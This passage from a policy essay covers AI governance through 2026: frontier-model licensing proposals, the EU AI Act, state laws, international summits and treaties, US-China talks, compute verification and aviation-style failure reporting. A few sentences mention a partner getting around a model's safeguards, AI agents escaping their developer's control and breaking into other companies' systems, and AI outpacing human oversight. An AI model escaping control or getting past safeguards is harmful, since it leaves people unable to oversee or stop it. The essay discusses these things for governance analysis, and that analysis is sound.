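ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August, Congress was asking why the center had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politicians will soften unwelcome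 results, but others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more money.

Some of the center's work still reaches the public through companies. In October the data company Scale released DualChem, a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, under a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). A House committee has also advanced a bill that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The law would make it harder for a president to close the center.

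Developers have given both national institutes early access to their models. Anthropic said that American and British government bodies had spent thousands of hours attacking its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models before their release in June 2026, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). The European Commission got access to Anthropic's latest models only around that time (The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026)). So the office with the strongest powers started testing later than the institute with the most testing experience, which can't compel a developer to do anything.

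### How a license would work

Licensing shifts the burden of proof from officials to developers. A developer has to wait until it has given officials enough evidence, instead of being free to proceed unless they find a reason to stop it.

A licensing law first has to set a threshold, which can be an amount of training compute or a dangerous ability. A developer knows how much compute it will use before training starts, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. A developer above the threshold then applies to an agency. It might submit its security arrangements and the tests it plans to run during training to get permission to train. It would submit the results of those tests, perhaps with an auditor's report, to get permission to release. Officials have better evidence at the release stage, but a decision then comes too late to prevent damage inside the company.

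The agency can attach conditions to the license, such as requiring the developer to admit inspectors, protect the weights and reapply after a major change. If the developer breaks them, the agency can suspend or revoke the license. Suspension or revocation works well for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can cut off its customers within hours, but it does little once the developer has published the weights.

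### The licensing proposals of 2023

In the best-known endorsement of licensing, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Blumenthal hoped to pass AI legislation that year, according to thevergetoday's *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year’s end*.

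Congress never voted on the framework. Two years later the senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers who refused would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee when it was introduced on September 29, 2025, and was still there in June 2026.

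By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind about licensing, and he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

### What governments enacted instead

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, required developers to report on certain AI models but not to get permission to train them. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to describe how they protected the weights and share the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

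The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk," and the developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks and protect it against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

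In 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the act. It moved the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, which are the part of the act closest to Suleyman's proposal. But a developer can still release a model in Europe without the Commission's prior approval.

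California nearly adopted a stronger law. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully and to hire outside auditors every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer would have judged that risk itself, but the state attorney general could have sued. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that it could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

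A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which drops the shutdown and audit requirements and the ban on risky releases. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety policy and follow it, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The legislature's version forbade developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and creates an office to oversee developers. Both states also require developers to report serious incidents.

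Other democracies have made similar choices. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but doesn't require them to apply for a license. China reviews public chatbots before launch, but mainly for political content.

### One model under each rule

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model on 100,000 H100 chips for 100 days. At 40% of full speed, the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁶ over the 100 days. At $2 per chip per hour, the run costs $480 million.

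| Rule | Threshold | When the run crosses it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Day 3 | Notify the Commission within two weeks, then evaluate the model and reduce its risks |
| Biden's order (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations | Day 29 | Report its plans, security and test results |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Day 29 | Keep a shutdown ability, hire auditors and not release a model with unreasonable risk |
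| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Day 29 | Publish a safety policy and a report on the model |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much like SB 53 | Day 29 | Much like SB 53 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (not passed) | 10²⁶ operations | Day 29 | Submit the model for federal testing before release |

None of the rules in force would stop the company from finishing the run or releasing the model. California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of the cost of training, while the EU's maximum fine would be $60 million. Inflection's example run of 7 × 10²⁵ operations would have crossed only the EU's threshold.

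### Washington's measures in 2026

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier AI on May 21, 2026, but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order he signed on June 2 as a scaled-back version.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the signed order published in the Federal Register, creates a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model." The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize a mandatory license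 for developing or releasing a model.

The Congressional Research Service noted that such a review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or officials set the criteria too narrowly. Outsiders have little chance of checking the criteria because, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the NSA's assessments.

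On June 12, ten days after the administration ruled out licenses, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Any such access would require an export license, with penalties for violations (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

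Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and had exposed only minor software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments," according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

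Lutnick lifted the export controls on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

For 18 days, the United States had a partial form of licensing. Officials could withdraw a model almost at once, but they had published no threshold and no standard that Anthropic could meet to get it back. The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks export law clearly covers a model's weights, but doubts that it covers a foreigner who merely uses a model running on American servers. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members also doubted that existing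 law covered it. The policy researcher Helen Toner told the Financial Times that the controls also kept allied governments from using the models for cyberdefense.

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block an unsafe release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This would resemble licensing, except that a developer could release its model unless officials objected. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September, and Congress appears not to have passed such a law by early December.

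In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan preferred audits. Their 269-page draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Like the Senate plan, the draft would override some state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

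The White House accord that six companies signed twelve days later left the question open. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Trump said he would appoint about ten people to watch over the companies. In November, ABC News reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

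### The case for and against licensing

Critics fear that established companies would capture the licensing system. A $10 million application would add 2% to the cost of a $500 million training run but 50% to the cost of a $20 million one, and large companies can lobby the officials who write the rules. Suleyman's admitted conflict of interest over open models makes this fear reasonable.

Defenders reply that a high threshold exempts small developers. The companies' behavior also counts against the idea that strict rules benefit them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and Altman turned against prior approval while OpenAI was a market leader. But a well-funded newcomer trying to reach the frontier would exceed the threshold and face officials who had worked with its competitors for years.

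Thresholds based on compute also go out of date. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU's limit. Developers also keep building larger models, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025. A fixed limit can therefore miss dangerous small models while covering a growing number of ordinary large ones.

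Legislators can let an agency update the threshold, as the EU did. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if the model's abilities justify it. The NSA's test avoids the problem by measuring an ability directly. But developers can't plan for a standard they don't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it fairly.

The June dispute added to concerns about fairness. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its earlier decision to blacklist the company, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the new controls. Days before the order, Amodei had written that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors found unacceptably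 risky, with protections against political favoritism. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should write standards and procedures if the government is going to switch models on and off.

This is a stronger argument for a licensing statute than against one, because officials have shown they will act without one. Improvised orders may also damage the voluntary testing that the US government relies on. A cyber law expert asked in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* why a developer would cooperate if it thought the tests were inaccurate and could still lead to such aggressive action. A legal duty to submit to testing would at least apply equally to all companies, whether or not they cooperate.

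The practical obstacle to licensing is a lack of expertise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, spends close to $1 billion a year, about 100 times CAISI's budget. An agency as small as CAISI would probably either delay every application or approve whatever developers submitted. Britain has the technical staff to run a licensing system but no law establishing one. The EU has most of the legal powers but gained access to some frontier models only recently.

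### Taxes and retraining

Suleyman and Bhaskar's tax proposal, which includes a tax on automation, has made almost no progress. They worry that if AI replaces many workers, revenue from income and payroll taxes will fall along with wages, just as more people need help.

American taxes already favor automation. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the effective US tax rate was more than 25% on labor but only about 5% on software and equipment. If these taxes add to a company's costs, work worth $100,000 in wages costs at least $125,000. Software priced at $118,000 would cost about $124,000, so the company would save money by automating even though the software costs 18% more than the worker before tax.

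In July 2025 Congress widened this advantage by permanently restoring a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including computer chips, in the year they buy it. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "robot tax" that October, and Amodei had suggested a levy on AI companies' revenue a few months earlier, but neither became law. No large economy appears to have introduced a general automation tax. South Korea came closest in 2017, when it reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation.

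Governments have good reasons to be cautious about taxing automation. Officials would struggle to decide which software replaces workers and which helps them, and a country that acts alone may drive investment abroad. A broader tax on profits or capital income avoids the need to classify software, but it may still drive investment abroad.

Governments found retraining easier to accept. Britain plans to teach AI skills to 10 million workers by 2030, mostly through short free courses, and the Trump administration has encouraged states to spend existing training funds on AI skills. These programs mainly help people use AI in the jobs they have. Suleyman and Bhaskar wanted to prepare people for the loss of those jobs, which would require much longer training and support for people while they study.

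## Treaties and international bodies

If one country regulates AI on its own, developers may move abroad, and its laws can't stop someone from training a dangerous model elsewhere. The agenda's seventh step therefore asks countries, including adversaries, to agree on common rules and create international bodies to monitor AI. By December 2026, governments had set up scientific panels, held four large summits and opened one treaty for signature. No international agreement limited how capable an AI system could become, and no international inspector had the right to enter a data center.

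### The designs of 2023

Suleyman backed several designs between August and October 2023. The most ambitious is in the book, which calls for "our generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty," as quoted in the Issues in Science and Technology review. The treaty would set limits on technologies that cross borders. Suleyman and Bhaskar also propose an AI Audit Authority, an international body that would establish facts about the most advanced models. Its auditors would measure the size of models and check whether they had crossed thresholds such as being able to improve themselves or set their own goals.

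*The AI power paradox*, the essay Suleyman wrote with Ian Bremmer, proposes three separate regimes. Bremmer runs the consulting firm Eurasia Group, and Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) sets them out on a single page:

- A scientific panel, convened by the United Nations, would report regularly on what AI can do and what risks it poses. Its model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).
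- An arms-control regime would have the United States, China and their largest technology companies monitor one another, to prevent an all-out race and stop dangerous systems from spreading.
- A Geotechnology Stability Board would respond to crises. Its model is the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators look for weaknesses in the world's financial system.

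Bremmer and Suleyman wanted companies to sign the agreements alongside states, though states would keep the final say. Their proposed stability board could take an extremely dangerous model off the internet or direct national authorities to do so. The existing Financial Stability Board, by contrast, can't legally compel its members to do anything.

They also doubted the nuclear comparison that Suleyman used in his book a few weeks later. They wrote that AI systems are far easier to copy and steal than warheads, and that private companies control them. Governments might restrict the chips needed to train a model, but a finished model runs on far fewer chips. The two positions are compatible if the treaty mainly covers training. Their second regime still borrows inspection methods from arms control and applies them to chips and data centers.

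Bremmer and Suleyman argued that AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country, because a single uncontrolled model could do enormous damage. This argument is good for models that have already spread but weaker for frontier training, which American and Chinese companies dominate. An agreement between the two governments would cover most of that training for now.

In October Suleyman turned to the least demanding of these ideas. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023), he and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued that lawmakers needed to understand AI before they regulated it. Eight days later they joined Bremmer, Dario Amodei and three others in publishing a fuller plan, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). The panel would collect evidence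 on AI's capabilities and risks, estimate when developers would reach technical milestones, and help create common measurements. It would have independent funding and no power to regulate. Unlike the AI Audit Authority, it would not examine models itself, so companies would have to trust it enough to share what they knew.

### Scientific panels

The panel made the fastest progress of these designs. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, on November 1 and 2, 2023. Quartz lists a global expert panel inspired by the UN's climate panel among the summit's results. The panel became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, with advice from representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD.

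Bengio's report closely follows the 2023 plan in summarizing existing research without recommending policies. But companies have no duty to give it information, so it relies mainly on published work. Suleyman and colleagues wanted independent funding, but Britain's AI Security Institute provides the report's staff. The United States reportedly declined to back the second edition, in February 2026.

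The UN created its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. They must produce an annual summary report that informs policy without prescribing it, and their mandate excludes military AI. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

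The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, companies and researchers can discuss the panel's findings there, but the Dialogue doesn't negotiate binding rules. A second meeting is due in New York in 2027.

Neither panel fully copies the IPCC. Governments approve the summary of each major IPCC report line by line, which makes it hard for them to reject the findings later. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted scientists in charge instead of diplomats. This makes reports faster, which matters because a full IPCC assessment cycle takes about six years. But a government that had no part in approving a report can ignore it more easily.

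### Four summits and a network of institutes

The meetings that followed Bletchley produced declarations with many signatures and few duties. The table also includes two agreements made outside the summits.

| Text | Who accepted it | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Nothing binding; they agree to identify shared risks and develop policies at home |
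| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including China's Zhipu AI | Nothing binding; they promise to publish safety policies and to stop if they can't keep risks below their own thresholds |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | More than a dozen signatories, including the US, UK and EU | Binding once in force: protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI |
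| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Nothing binding; they share priorities such as wider access and sustainable energy use |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organizations, including the US, UK and China | Nothing binding; they support voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI |
| US-China statements, September 2026 | The two governments | Hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents |

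Governments at Bletchley also reached a deal with leading developers, including Inflection, to test new models before release. China signed the declaration but did not join the testing deal.

The companies made their strongest commitment in Seoul, where they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below agreed thresholds. Several wrote their first safety policy to meet this commitment, but no government can punish a company for breaking its promise.

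The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. A stricter statement might therefore have persuaded Britain to sign while making an American signature even less likely. A year later both countries accepted the Delhi declaration, which dealt more with the benefits of AI than with controlling it.

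Government institutes have cooperated more usefully on technical matters. Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member. The institutes jointly test the same models to learn why their results differ, which any future inspectorate would need to know. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The network is the closest governments have come to the AI Audit Authority, but it can't demand access to a model.

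Governments have not created a Geotechnology Stability Board, but the Financial Stability Board (FSB) has taken up a small part of the work such a board would do. The FSB's chair told finance ministers around the end of August 2026 that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.

### Talks between the United States and China

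President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. Eoin McNamara of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs called the agreement "nebulous." Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle was clear, but neither side could check whether the other followed it.

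Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The two governments held a first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

During Xi's state visit to Washington that month, both governments promised regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" and Beijing writes "AI." The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

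The channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. If American AI agents escaped their developer's control and broke into Chinese power companies, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might assume that the US government had ordered the attack. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation and would benefit both countries even if they agreed on nothing else.

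Such a warning can arrive in time only if the developer notices the problem and tells its government quickly. Officials must then decide that the incident is serious enough to report, and the other government must believe them. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on November 10 that the channel was for rapid warnings about serious incidents. He also expected the talks to cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). They had promised another round of talks by the end of November but do not appear to have announced any results by early December.

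### The Council of Europe convention

Only one international treaty deals with AI in general. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on September 5, 2024. The United States, Britain, the EU and Israel signed that day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. China did not take part.

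Countries that join must make sure AI systems used by public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks and effects of those systems and give people a way to complain when a system seriously affects their rights. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, though the treaty doesn't specify any.

The treaty's exemptions cover much of what the containment agenda addressed. Countries don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover national defense at all. It also generally excludes research on unreleased systems, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, so a frontier developer's training runs would mostly fall outside it. For private companies, each country can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or address the risks through other suitable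 measures.

Signing the convention mainly expresses an intention to join it. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. No signatory appears to have ratified it by the end of 2025. Once it is in force, countries will report to one another on their progress, but no court or inspectorate will enforce the treaty itself.

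### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

The G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU, became the main forum for this dispute in late 2025. At its Johannesburg summit that November, which Trump boycotted, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI. Deccan Herald noted that his proposal went against the position of the US government, which had rejected all efforts by international bodies to take centralized control of AI.

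The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026 and asked members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Sam Altman and Jensen Huang attended the first AI session, in North Carolina in September, and Canada was expected to argue for more attention to safety and public trust. The session produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), which emphasizes productivity and economic growth. Its voluntary objectives encourage members to share information about training workers and adopting AI.

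Stan points out that the G20 can't compel anyone, but that governments often cite its wording when they act at home. An agreed sentence against international oversight could therefore make national regulators more cautious.

That month, by contrast, Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. The next day the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the UN General Assembly Britain's help as an "honest broker" on global AI standards, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*.

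Burnham made a much more urgent appeal on November 30. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
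- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

A letter from the AI Security Institute had prompted the appeal. The letter told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though the institute was highly uncertain about this. It also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations," as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports.

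*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the prime minister's exchange with a parliamentary committee. Burnham suggested the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, and said some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, asked whether developers would accept these principles when Anthropic had just redacted much of METR's evidence.

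The guardrails would make some 2026 practices international, such as embedded evaluators and incident reports. They set no limit on compute or capability. The promise that people can intervene comes closest to Suleyman's idea of containment, but it will mean little until governments agree on how to test whether people can intervene in a given system. The AI Security Institute promised to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December 2026.

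Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis (Enikos, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a report by Politico). The leaders at Brown's London summit in April 2009 created the Financial Stability Board, which Bremmer and Suleyman later wanted to imitate. But those leaders met after banks had collapsed, and most of them wanted stronger rules. Burnham has to persuade an American government that had asked the G20 three months earlier not to build anything.

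Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the United States and China to join it. G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 27 and 28, 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). METR's latest estimate is that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the tasks would be about ten times as long by the summit.

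Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Waiting could prevent British rules from conflicting with a later agreement. McNamara instead recommends a Cold War approach in which one power makes a voluntary concession and then tries to persuade others to match it. Under that approach, Britain would require outside evaluators at home first and offer the results as evidence that the rule works.

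### What inspectors could count

The main practical obstacle to a treaty limiting AI is verification. A government that slows its own developers wants to check that its rivals have slowed theirs.

Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of tracking a scarce physical material. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Countries declare their stocks, and inspectors weigh them, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal undeclared work.

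Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to weapons-grade material, and McNamara suggests that governments could track them in the same way. Few factories make them, so a treaty organization could record each chip's serial number and owner. If a country declared a million chips but had secretly moved 30,000 of them, an inspector who asked to see 100 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that was missing (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

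Random checks can't reveal chips that were never on the register, such as smuggled ones. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of full speed. If smugglers brought roughly 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and all were as fast as H100s, those chips could support nearly five such runs at once. A register would therefore have to start with a difficult count of the chips already sold.

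Large data centers are harder to hide. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 29,000 H100s use around 40 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. But a developer could split the training run among ten sites of 4 megawatts each, which would look like ordinary data centers. Training would probably be slower because the sites would have to exchange data over long distances.

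The amount of compute that inspectors need to look for also shrinks over time, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. If better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in two years with an eighth of the compute, or about 3,600 H100s for 100 days. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering any limit on compute and inspecting more sites.

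It is harder still to tell what the chips are doing. The same data center can train a new model, run an old one for customers or simulate the weather. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched the snapshots. This could expose a false account of a large run. But developers would fear losing trade secrets, and each government would worry that the other had tampered with the chips or the inspection software.

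| What a treaty might limit | Can inspectors count it? | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| New advanced chips | Yes, if factories register them | Enriched uranium |
| Large data centers | Yes, mostly by satellite and power use | Reactors and enrichment plants |
| Training runs | Partly, with access to chips and records | Declared use of a reactor |
| Copies of weights | No | None |
| Better training methods | No | Weapon designs |

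Model weights are the hardest case for inspectors. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone, so no inspector could prove that a country had deleted every copy. Limits on training new models are therefore much more realistic than bans on existing ones.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor guide for other reasons. It entered into force in 1970, about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons, as McNamara notes. It also subjects countries without nuclear weapons to the strictest inspections, while an AI treaty would mainly have to restrain the two leading powers. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted countries to face serious consequences for leaving an AI agreement, but a country can leave the nuclear treaty on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

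Agreements between Washington and Moscow are a closer parallel, because each side accepted limits on its most powerful weapons. In 1972 they agreed to cap their missile launchers and relied on satellites, not inspectors on the ground, to count them. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing it. Much of AI development resembles biology because small teams can do dangerous work in buildings that look ordinary from outside.

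The United States and China could begin with the largest data centers, which their satellites can already find. They could exchange lists of sites and chips, then let inspectors visit a few sites each year. This would make a sudden, very large training run much harder to conceal, although neither government would learn how capable the other's models were. The United States would also have to open its companies' data centers to Chinese inspectors or to a neutral body that both countries trusted, and no such body exists.

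## Sharing failures without blame

The agenda's eighth step is a culture in which AI developers promptly report their failures so that others can avoid them. Such reports matter because often only the developer can tell when its models have misbehaved. Suleyman and Bhaskar's model is aviation, which shields pilots from most punishment if they report an honest mistake. AI companies had no such protection when they disclosed serious failures in 2026, and California sued one of them in November.

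### How aviation learns from mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no authority over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, and has received more than two million in all.

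People filing a report write their names on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts read the report, call the person if they need more detail, then return the strip with a date stamp and keep no copy of the name. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards and add many of the remaining reports to a public database.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof of having reported. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

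- The pilot reported within ten days.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

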